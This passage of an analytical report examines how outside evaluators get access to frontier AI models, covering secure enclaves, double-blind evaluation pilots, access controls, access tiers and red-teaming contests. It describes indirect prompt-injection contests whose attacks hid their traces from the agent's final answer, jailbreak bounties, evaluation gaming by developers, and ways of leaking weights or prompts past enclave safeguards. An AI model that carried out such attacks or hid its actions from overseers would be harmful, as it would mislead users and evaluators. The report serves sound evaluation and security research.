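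*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that on-site evaluations are common in fields such as nuclear power. The "clean teams" used in company mergers are another precedent, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites guidance on them. A clean team sees confidential information from both companies but passes on only what the two have agreed to share. A team studying a model could work the same way, and the developer might also ask team members not to work for a rival for some time afterwards.

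Having researchers study the model in a controlled room protects the weights file well if they can't connect their own devices or reach the internet. But it does little to keep evaluators' test questions secret, because evaluators have to enter the questions on the developer's machines.

### Why evaluators need privacy too

Debates about access mostly concern the developer's secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators' secrets matter as much. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_M what the owner needs to know about the evaluation. P_E and R_E are the same for the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when

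P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

or in words, when each side needs something the other wants to hide. The evaluator may need the model's activations, for example, while the developer wants to watch the evaluator's prompts to make sure that nobody is misusing the model.

A developer that sees the test questions could train on them. Suppose a model can really solve 60% of a test but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions. Its score will be

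0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68

or 68%. Nobody has to cheat for this to happen, because logged prompts can get into training data by accident. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models examined.

A developer that knows how a test works can game it even without seeing the questions. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars used steering-wheel position, speed and other clues to detect an emissions test and adjust their emission controls. An AI developer wouldn't need such clues, since it usually knows when a test is happening and still controls the model. Test questions about hacking or weapons may also contain information that a government doesn't want a company to have.

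Evaluators currently depend mostly on developers' promises. Some developers offer not to keep prompts, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators can verify this. For the same reason, the ARC-AGI reasoning test's creators tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

A reasonable objection to this secrecy is that it stops developers from helping auditors. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could help by giving evaluators more information and access, even if evaluators then waste some time rediscovering what the company knows. Their reply seems right for a fixed set of questions, which a leak would ruin, but it is less convincing for an open-ended investigation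 like the one at OpenAI, where the investigators had no secret test to protect and badly needed help finding the right data.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is part of a computer that the hardware seals off from everyone, including whoever runs the machine. An evaluation in one goes roughly like this:

1. One side rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. That side can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
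2. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the file. The chip signs the hash with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into it. The signed statement is called an attestation.
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. If they match, the enclave is running the agreed software.
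4. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted. Each side also submits its code and reviews the other's.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, so the cloud company can't read the contents by inspecting the machine. According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break these guarantees. This assumes that neither the hardware nor the software has a serious flaw.

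Step 4 is awkward because the code that runs a frontier model contains trade secrets too. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The list would include multiplying two tables of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection.

### What the pilots tested

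OpenMined, a non-profit that develops the privacy software PySyft, ran a small trial with Anthropic and the UK's AISI in 2024. They put GPT-2 in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip and tested it on five rows of a biology dataset. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the trial as the first practical test of these enclaves for AI evaluation across two organisations. Neither side risked exposing secrets, because the model and dataset were both public. The evaluators could still see the model's architecture.

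In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first trial with real secrets on both sides, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an audit-research organisation, tested the model with held-back prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

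This was real progress, but evaluators still had to trust Google quite a lot. Google owned the model, supplied the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash. Google also kept some of its own code in the system because replacing it would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI could not inspect all of that code but accepted the arrangement.

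*Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a partial remedy for uninspected code. Automated tools would check the private code inside an enclave and publish only their verdicts and a signed hash that ties the verdicts to that exact code. An evaluator would then know that the code had passed certain checks, but not whether the checks were good enough.

The Gemini pilot was also a black-box test, in which evaluators sent prompts to a small model running on a single chip and read its answers. The pilot showed that an enclave can keep a test private, but not that outsiders can use one to study a closed model's internals.

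The best evidence on studying a model's internals in an enclave comes from an open model. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran vLLM-Lens in an enclave on GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights, using eight Nvidia H200 chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the enclave added about 33% to the running time, compared with about 7% when the model was only answering prompts. They published these results on the blog of Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform and has a commercial interest in selling it.

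The difference comes from how the main processor and the AI chip communicate. Generating one token takes hundreds of instructions, which the main processor normally records once and then replays as a single command. vLLM-Lens turns this replay off so it can copy activations along the way. The two chips then exchange many more messages, and the enclave encrypts each one.

A second set of timings suggests that the enclave causes less of the slowdown than vLLM-Lens does. A run that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with vLLM-Lens outside an enclave and 2.168 seconds inside one. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that replaying the layers nobody is inspecting would recover some of the lost time. Even without that, the delay matters little for a research project, though it would be intolerable in a busy public service.

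Trask and colleagues give a lower overhead of less than 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia, not their pilot. They found that legal agreements and code review delayed them more than computing did. Larger models will also need enclaves that span many machines, which the team has not yet built.

### The ICML proposal

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, combines an enclave with a research API. The enclave uses confidential computing to protect the model while it runs. A standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" lets evaluators analyse the model's internals without seeing its raw weights. A controlled exit limits which results can leave, and therefore how much of the model anyone could extract.

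Pour Demain has a similar design, in which evaluators could capture activations, steer the model, compute gradients with respect to the prompt and see which specialised parts of the network handled each token.

The controlled exit is useful because it works even if nobody spots a malicious experiment. Take the probe from earlier, which returns 10,000 scores. At two bytes each, they fill 20 kilobytes. A dishonest evaluator could write code that disguises pieces of the weights as scores, but copying a one-terabyte model this way would take

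10¹² bytes ÷ 20,000 bytes = 50 million

experiments. Smaller secrets are much harder to protect. The number of layers in a model fits in one byte, and McCann-Sayles and Verma say that even the size of the weights file can be highly sensitive.

Somebody also has to decide which results may leave the enclave. If the developer's staff read them first, they may learn what the evaluator was testing. An automatic filter there would avoid this, but both sides would have to agree on its rules in advance, which is difficult when the evaluator doesn't yet know what the results will be.

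The proposal sets out a threat model (an account of who might attack the system and how), analyses the remaining risks and presents three layouts that distribute trust differently. Its abstract gives no test results or overhead figures. It describes the underlying hardware technology as ready for production, but the interface as a design that still has to be built and validated. It calls for a pilot facility, which seems the right next step.

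### How far can anyone trust the hardware?

Calling confidential computing "production-ready" is generous if the two sides distrust each other. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology makes attacks harder but is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks.

In an AI evaluation, that administrator might work for one of the two sides. If the machine is in the developer's building, the developer has the best chance of attacking it to read the test questions. If it is in the evaluator's building, the weights are at greater risk. An independent data centre seems the best compromise, but a developer may not want to put the weights, its most valuable file, there.

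*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) warns that, without breaking the encryption, an observer may be able to infer what a model is processing from the time it takes to generate each token. Ordinary bugs are another risk. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of an enclave system (a TEE, or trusted execution environment, is an enclave) that Meta was about to launch. Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems, partly fixed four, and deliberately left eight minor ones unfixed. Even with its resources, Meta needed outsiders to find those flaws, and an enclave assembled for one evaluation may never be checked as carefully.

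*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that enclaves for evaluation were one to four years away. It said they might need new chips and that their resistance to attack was unclear. The Gemini pilot came near the early end of that range and tested whether the system worked, but it did not test whether the system could withstand a determined attacker.

### RUSI's list of controls

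Most leaks have simpler causes than an attack on a chip, such as a stolen password or an account that nobody closed. Hurel and colleagues recommend controls for seven kinds of risk, and the table lists the main ones.

| Risk | Technical controls | Procedures and contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Enclaves, environments that block exports, watermarked outputs | Session logs, staff screening, data destruction |
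| Capability reconstruction | Separated systems, an API limited to the agreed task | Need-to-know approval, review of query patterns, a ban on logging data for distillation |
| Jailbreaks | Sandboxed fine-tuning | Time limits, coordinated disclosure |
| Weaponisation | Access tiers based on clearance or the scope of the test | Vetting, prompt reporting of dangerous capabilities, legal protection for good-faith research |
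| Accidental exposure | Enclaves, tools that detect data leaving | Security training, duty to report incidents |
| Stolen logins | Multifactor authentication, hardware keys, minimal permissions | Monitoring, a security check before access begins |
| Lingering access | Logins that expire automatically | Regular reviews, a checklist for ending access |

Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for every technical control, while evaluators share responsibility for all the contracts and most of the procedures. This makes sense because the developer runs the systems. Many of the controls are also cheap. For example, a login that expires automatically costs almost nothing and works even if no one builds the ICML architecture.

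The list has no row for model manipulation, although the Access–Risk Matrix rates this risk high for evaluators who can change a model's internals. Giving them a separate copy of the model and deleting it afterwards would address much of this risk. The list also protects the developer far better than the evaluator. For example, session logs and reviews of query patterns show the developer the evaluator's questions. A monitor inside the enclave could avoid this by alerting the developer only when it detected misuse, though the two sides would still have to agree on what counts as misuse.

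### What these controls can't prevent

An enclave cannot control how researchers later use what they learn in it. A researcher who learns how a model's refusals work may use that knowledge at another company or to attack the model. Contracts can discourage this, but they are hard to enforce when the researcher takes away only knowledge.

Researchers can also misuse results they have permission to see. A helpful-only model's answer to a question about weapons might be only a few kilobytes, so a limit on outgoing data won't stop it. In a double-blind test, the developer wouldn't know that somebody had asked. The enclave could grade the answers and release only the scores, which would be much safer. But evaluators often learn a lot from reading the answers, as SecureBio did when GPT-5.5 said it was refusing to help and then offered an alternative plan.

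A developer could submit one model for testing and serve another to the public. Attestation can prevent this only if it covers the weights as well as the software. The enclave would have to hash the weights as it loads them, and the public service would have to prove that it runs weights with the same hash. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype on Amazon's enclaves that publishes signed test results in a public registry, so users can check whether the model they are using passed.

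A hash can show that two files differ, but not whether the difference matters. Storing the weights at lower precision to save money would change the hash, and so would removing the model's refusals. A helpful-only version's hash will never match the released model's, so an evaluator who tests the helpful-only version has to trust the developer's account of how closely the two are related, or get enough access to compare them.

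## Is it better to have many researchers with shallow access or a few with deep access?

Research APIs, supervised rooms and enclaves take a lot of staff time, so a developer can offer them to only a few outside teams. Ordinary accounts with some free credit are cheap enough to give to hundreds of researchers. A developer with a limited budget for outside scrutiny has to divide it between the two.

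The best argument for many researchers is that nobody knows in advance who will find the next flaw. A handful of evaluators can't cover every language and profession in which people use a model. Having more researchers also makes it more likely that someone will repeat an experiment and catch a mistake, and that some will have no obligations to the developer. Harrington and Vermeulen argue that no single outside organisation can do all the external research, because it would become a bottleneck and lack the range of expertise needed.

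The best argument for giving a few researchers deep access is that a developer can get to know five people well enough to trust them with activations or a helpful-only model. It can check their backgrounds and teach them its tools, which it can't do for 500. Solaiman and colleagues add that the number of people with access affects how well anyone can manage misuse.

### A discovery calculation

Suppose a model has one serious flaw, and each of n people has an independent chance p of finding it. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For five deep evaluators with a 30% chance each, that gives

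1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

and for 500 shallow researchers with a 1% chance each, it gives

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The larger group is more likely to find the flaw, even though each member is 30 times less likely to succeed. But this holds only if the flaw shows up in the model's outputs. If it doesn't, the 500 researchers with shallow access won't find it, and adding more wouldn't help. The deep evaluators would still have an 83% chance, assuming they are equally good at finding both kinds of flaw.

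The better choice therefore depends on what share of serious flaws are visible in a model's outputs. If that share is about 84%, the two groups find equally many flaws, and together they would find about 97% of them. Nobody knows the real share, which is a good reason to use both groups.

### When everyone misses the same thing

People who test models read the same papers and copy each other's techniques, so their chances are not independent. The table shows how much this could matter.

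| Assumption about a flaw visible in outputs | Five deep evaluators | 500 shallow researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works independently | 83% | 99% |
| There is a 40% chance that the whole group has a blind spot | 58% | 60% |
| The group has only a few methods (two for the deep evaluators, 20 for the others) | 51% | 18% |

In the second row, each person's overall chance is still 30% or 1%, but all successes fall in the 60% of cases without a blind spot. Even with 5,000 shallow researchers, the group's chance of success would stay at 60%. In the third row, everyone who uses the same method succeeds or fails together, so 500 people amount to 20 separate attempts. They would need about 178 different methods to match five independent deep evaluators.

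Both groups probably have this problem. Deep evaluators come from a small professional circle with many ties to the companies, and hobbyists learn from the same public examples. A developer would therefore gain more from adding an evaluator with an unfamiliar method than from adding another who works like its existing ones.

### What public contests have found

The start-up Gray Swan runs public red-teaming contests, in which people compete for prizes by making AI systems misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people entered one in spring 2025 and made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. More than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. Several of the models were not yet public, and entrants saw them without their real names, so broad testing can begin before a model's release.

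*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack also had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer. The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

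These results support broad testing, but Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled entrants had a disproportionate influence on them. The most widely effective attack came from one person, who submitted 63 nearly identical versions of it. It worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

The case for an open contest is stronger when researchers differ in skill. Suppose that only ten of the 500 researchers can find a flaw, and each has a 50% chance of finding it. The average is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of them finds it is 99.9%. If the developer instead invited 50 of the 500 at random, it would miss all ten about 35% of the time. An open contest includes all ten without the developer having to know who they are.

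The number of successes is a poor measure of the number of distinct flaws, because entrants reused attacks that worked. Successes against weak models also may not show how vulnerable strong ones are. When the researchers retried a sample of successful attacks, none of those that had worked on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.

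The contest also tested only harms that the organisers had thought of. They told entrants exactly which harmful action to cause and asked companies to switch off filters. This is a good way to measure how easily attackers can cause a known kind of failure, but it is unlikely to reveal a danger that nobody has listed.

Bug bounties have a similar limitation. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) became an ongoing private programme and doubled its top reward to $50,000. To win it, someone must find a universal jailbreak that defeats a biosafety challenge OpenAI set in advance. The reward shows how much OpenAI will pay for such a flaw, but not how often people find one.

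### Researchers without an invitation

Most outside researchers are not in a contest, and companies' terms of service prohibit much of what they need to do. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Free credits don't necessarily lift these restrictions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) notes that Anthropic offered safety researchers $1,000 or more in API credit, but that its standard usage policies still applied.

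Longpre and colleagues ask developers for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts and would offer a transparent appeal if it did. In return, researchers would avoid harming users and keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days after reporting it. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after reading an early draft of the paper.

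In the discovery calculation, if fear of suspension drove away half of the 500 researchers at random, the chance of finding the flaw would fall only from 99% to 92%. It would be much worse if fear kept everyone away from the same subject, because no one would be looking for flaws there. Longpre and colleagues report signs of this, with researchers tempted to study milder attacks instead of more dangerous ones. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among people who already did such research, so it can't show how many others gave up.

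Longpre and colleagues also argue that a safe harbour would not help criminals, because it protects only people who are later found to have followed the rules. This argument is convincing for lawsuits, but less so for account suspensions. A company has to decide whether to block a suspicious account while the requests are still arriving, when a careful researcher and a criminal can look the same. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or other trusted bodies vouch for accounts and take responsibility for any misuse.

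### What a small team adds

A safe harbour would make it easier to test public products, but researchers would still struggle to explain what they found. Longpre and colleagues point out, for example, that an outsider whose request is blocked often can't tell whether a filter caught it, the model refused it or the interface cut off the answer. The developer would fix each problem differently.

A small team with deeper access can separate these causes. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave the UK's AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails and access to its internal safety monitors between May and August 2025. AISI could therefore test the parts of the system separately. The three investigators who examined the Hugging Face attack also needed internal transcripts to work out what the agents were trying to do, so researchers with ordinary accounts could not have done it, however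 many there were.

Deep access doesn't guarantee success. In Taylor and colleagues' blind test, a team with probes and fine-tuning was right about only two models in five, so the assumed 30% chance per evaluator is not obviously too low. Deep evaluations have also produced far fewer published results than contests, and a developer can't repeat the same investigation with 400 teams to see how often they succeed.

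Finding some important flaws depends more on a wide range of skills than on deep access. CyberScoop reported that outside researchers combined software vulnerabilities with a known way of hijacking AI agents, which let them take over another user's agent about half the time. Someone who knew only about language models, or only about ordinary software, could easily have missed this attack.

### Should outside safety groups get the same models as company staff?

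Nardo (2026), in *Model access for third-parties*, argues that safety groups outside the companies should have roughly the same models as the companies' own employees. Nardo's main concern is research output, because a group whose AI assistants are months out of date will achieve less with the same people and money. The post started the mid-2026 online discussion in which researchers complained about Fable 5's safeguards.

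Nardo illustrates this with estimates based on a forecast of AI progress. In June 2028, the best internal models would make software research 2.8 times as fast, while models three months older would make it about twice as fast. By February 2029, the speedups would be 84 times and nine times. The same three-month delay would put outsiders much further behind because progress would be faster. On this basis, Nardo thinks equal access might be worth more to outside groups than a tenfold increase in staff.

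That conclusion depends heavily on the forecast. The estimated advantage in 2028 is only about 40%, and Nardo says the table probably overstates the gap because much of the outsiders' work isn't software research. Still, the basic argument holds without an 84-fold speed-up. If AI does much of the work of checking AI companies, companies that keep the best models to themselves will have an advantage over their critics.

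Governments can also restrict access. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, but the US government restricted it three days later because of a jailbreak useful for hacking. The model returned to users worldwide on July 1, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Nardo published the post that day and gave perhaps a 10% chance that this would be the last widely available generation of models. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 to the public.

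One reply to Nardo distinguished between using a model as a research assistant and studying the model itself, and judged the two about equally important. A researcher who uses a model to write code needs a recent version, generous usage limits and few mistaken refusals. Someone studying the model needs fine-tuning, access to its internals or the ability to write the start of its answers. An organisation may have one kind of access without the other. As far as Nardo knew, groups such as METR and AISI could test unreleased models but could not use the best internal ones to speed up their own research.

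This distinction helps in choosing between many researchers and a few, because a developer can offer a research assistant to far more people than it can support in studying activations. The same reply suggested that giving access to one outsider for every five employees need not raise the real risk much. That agrees with the leak calculation above, which added 200 outsiders to 1,000 employees, but only if the outsiders are as reliable as the staff.

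People who want equal access still disagree about who should get it first. Nardo lists several groups, including evaluators, forecasters, academics and grant-makers, but concedes that three to five organisations might account for most of the benefit. Another reply proposed adding safety researchers to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives Mythos models to organisations that run critical software. *Third-party model access* (2026), a page Nardo edited the next day, still lists the order of priority and the possible downsides as open questions. It also links to another post by Nardo, "I can't think of great interventions for ensuring third-party model access."

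Evaluators that already test unreleased models seem the best group to start with. Letting them use those models for their own work would give more people access for longer, but the developer has already had to decide whether to trust these evaluators.

### Combining the two

A developer could use both groups by opening a model to hundreds of people, sorting what they find and sending the unusual cases to a few evaluators who can inspect the model's internals. This would fit the idea of giving researchers the minimum access their work requires, which Bucknall and Trager also support.

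Dziemian and colleagues already did part of this in their contest. They gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes. They left open whether reading a model's reasoning or activations could expose an attack that its final answer conceals, a question that suits evaluators with deep access.

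When evaluators with deep access make a model fail by changing its activations, the developer could also offer a prize for a prompt that produces the same failure. This would help show whether ordinary users could run into it.

Developers don't routinely publish what outside testing costs them, but the known figures allow a rough comparison.

| Arrangement | Main work for staff | Computing | Payments |
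|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 of credit for each of 500 researchers | Reviewing applications and appeals | $500,000 at list prices | None |
| A contest with 272,000 attempts | Helping to design scenarios, sorting successes | About $8,000 | $40,000 in prizes |
| A private bounty | Vetting entrants, checking claims | Low, unless entrants automate their attempts | Up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak |
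| An investigation like METR's at OpenAI | Supplying data, giving interviews | Roughly $400,000 in credits | None to METR |

The estimate of the contest's computing cost assumes 10,000 tokens per attempt at $3 per million, the input price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025. List prices overstate the developer's own computing costs. Even so, three people with deep access used nearly as much credit as 500 people with shallow access would.

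Sorting the findings could take more work than collecting them. One person would need about 18 weeks to check 8,648 successful attacks at five minutes each. Software can do much of this by grouping near-copies, and automated judges already decided most of the contest's results. If five evaluators with deep access then split 1% of the successes and spent two days on each case, the work would take them about seven weeks.

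Sorting also loses some of the benefit of a crowd. If 500 people have a 99% chance of finding a flaw but the sorting process recognises its importance only 70% of the time, the flaw has about a 70% chance of reaching the deep evaluators, who would have had an 83% chance of finding it on their own. And the crowd will never report a flaw that doesn't show up in outputs. A developer should therefore leave its deep evaluators time to search for flaws themselves, even when they have a long queue of the crowd's findings to check.

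## How would access be matched to a model's danger and a researcher's trustworthiness?

Tiered access means setting rules in advance for who may do what with which model. More dangerous models require stronger evidence that a researcher is trustworthy, or tighter controls. Developers mostly don't work this way yet. In May 2026 Hurel and colleagues described access decisions as ad hoc, with security expectations and even vocabulary differing between agreements.

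The more dangerous a model is, the more closely evaluators need to examine it, and the fewer people should be able to use it freely. Charnock and colleagues recommend deeper access for evaluators as models become more capable, while Toh and Jain recommend narrower access. These recommendations don't really conflict, because the first concerns a few evaluators and the second concerns everyone. But a developer that used one scale for both groups would give one of them the wrong level of access.

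| Scheme | What it ranks | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Who assigns the tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues, AL1 to AL3 | How much an evaluator can see and do | Prompting, with basic information | Full internals, with detailed records | The developer, guided by the EU's code of practice |
| *Frontier AI Auditing*, AAL-1 to AAL-4 | How far others can rely on an audit | A short audit of one system | Continuous checks built to catch deception | Mostly left open |
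| Toh and Jain, Tiers 1 to 3 | AI systems, by danger and purpose | Anyone, anonymously | Vetted organisations, with full records | Independent bodies |

### What AL1 to AL3 grant

Charnock and colleagues' levels combine access to the model, information about it and time to test it. Each level includes everything in the level below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
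|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompting before release, a helpful-only version, raw chain of thought, filters on or off | Topics in the training data, the system prompt, the safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, token probabilities, the filters' responses | Detailed methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
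| AL3 | Full activations, gradients and logits, training with any loss function, the filters themselves | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | A step change, when the release decision depends on the results |

Like the black-box and white-box labels, the levels rank how deep the access goes, which is different from how dangerous it is. Even AL1 includes the helpful-only version, so a developer that treated the levels as a security ranking could give the most dangerous version of the model to its least trusted evaluators.

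Charnock and colleagues reduce this problem by letting developers mix levels, so an evaluator could have AL2 access to the model with AL1 information. They also describe how one kind of access affects the value of another. For example, token probabilities can partly make up for a short test, and detailed documents are less useful to someone who has no time to read them. Even the complete training data may not reveal a backdoor that would show up in the activations.

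In January 2026 they considered AL2 clearly achievable for frontier companies. They called AL3 more experimental and knew of no outside evaluators who had piloted white-box access to a closed model.

### Levels of confidence in an audit

Two audits with the same access can deserve different amounts of trust, because one team may have checked the company's statements while the other accepted them. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore ranks audits by how confident others can be in their conclusions.

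An AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks. The auditors test one system through an API and rely heavily on what the company says. AAL-2 takes months and adds grey-box access, interviews with staff, and checks that the model under test is the one the public uses. At AAL-3 the auditors stay for years, with white-box access and the authority to examine anything. At AAL-4 they assume the company may be trying to deceive them, so they also inspect buildings at short notice and dismantle samples of the hardware to look for tampering.

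*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 cost several million dollars a year. It recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, but does not otherwise specify which level a company needs. In January 2026 it judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

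The requirements for auditors also become stricter at higher levels. An AAL-1 auditor must disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, auditors need accreditation and must observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and industry. At AAL-3, the company under audit can no longer pay them. This matches access to trustworthiness more directly than Charnock and colleagues do, since their levels describe the access an evaluator gets but don't set criteria for who should get it.

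The two sets of levels are easy to confuse. An AAL-1 auditor can see logits, whereas under Charnock and colleagues' scheme even token probabilities are unavailable until AL2. The two sides could therefore interpret a contract promising "level 1 access" differently.

### Three tiers for everyone

Toh and Jain start with the AI system and ask who should be able to use it. Tier 1, for learning, consists of deliberately limited models that anyone could use or download anonymously. Tier 2, for research and development, would require registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 covers the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations could use. Developers would log all use of these systems, and nobody could download the weights.

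Four ratings determine a system's tier: its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the possible consequences in its field of use (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). Each rating points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one wins:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Suppose a small model for designing proteins gets a 1 for capability, autonomy and declared use, but a 3 because biological design could have severe consequences. Its highest rating puts it in Tier 3, even if its developer made it for classrooms. This rule stops a developer from using a harmless stated purpose to offset a dangerous ability, but one mistaken high rating can restrict access to a fairly harmless model.

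Toh and Jain want national AI safety institutes or similar independent bodies to assign the tiers, and an international standards body to publish the criteria. This would take the decision away from companies with a commercial interest in it. But the tiers are too broad to settle most disputes about research access. Almost any frontier model would fall in Tier 3 for its capability alone, so the tier wouldn't distinguish a model that is dangerous in biology from one that isn't. Read literally, Tier 3 would also bar the public from the strongest chat models they use now.

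Toh and Jain place auditors and people who attack models to test them outside the tiers, in a "cross-cutting access class". They would require structured access for this class in Tiers 2 and 3 but don't specify how deep it should go, so their scheme needs something like AL1 to AL3 to define the depth. Özcan and colleagues also propose tiers, but for deciding which weights to publish, and publishing weights gives everyone the same access.

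### "Appropriate" access in Europe

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) has no access tiers. Signatories promise evaluators model versions with few safeguards and, "as appropriate", access to activations, gradients and logits. The Code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk, through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues interpret those three standards as matching AL1, AL2 and AL3, but acknowledge that others could read the Code differently.

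The word makes it easy for a developer to argue that activations are not necessary for a particular test. The industry's guidance is no firmer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices that its member companies follow "where appropriate".

The Code is much clearer about time, giving at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at most about a quarter of the Code's figure. If a test takes eight working days to set up, run and analyse, an evaluator with 20 days can find a mistake and repeat the test, but an evaluator with five days can't finish it once. A shorter period doesn't automatically break the Code, because the 20 days are an example and some methods need less time.

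To qualify under the Code, outside evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, suitable security and an agreement to protect confidential information. The Code suggests a relevant PhD, development of a widely used test or three years' work in the field as signs of expertise. It also bars developers from storing or analysing evaluators' prompts and the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission.

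A developer can skip outside evaluation of a model if the model is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed, or if the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code is voluntary. Companies can use it to help them comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page says that the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gave August 2, 2026 as the start date for enforcing the underlying rules, including through official requests for access to models. Outside enforcement, the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing*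 (2025) already uses the Code's standards to assess eight developers, three of them Chinese.

### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in Charnock et al.). It also recommends giving evaluators the system prompt, training information, earlier internal test results and known weaknesses, where relevant. If ordinary users can fine-tune a model, evaluators should be able to as well.

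"Sufficient" has the same weakness as "appropriate", since both sides can claim to follow it. The conditions on independence are easier to check, because a reader can compare them with a contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that an evaluator's payment must not depend on its findings and that the evaluator must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. The fine-tuning rule is also fairly concrete, because anyone can see whether a developer sells fine-tuning on the model.

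### Programmes that already vet users

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, matches access to trustworthiness in one field, cybersecurity. OpenAI verifies applicants' identities and lets those who pass use more permissive models for defensive security work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program similarly lets vetted security professionals bypass safeguards that block legitimate work.

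A security researcher who passes the checks may get fewer refusals, but not activations, gradients or a stable copy of an old version. Hurel and colleagues also note that OpenAI's programme covers only cybersecurity. Someone studying deception or biological risk would have to negotiate separately, even if OpenAI had already judged them trustworthy.

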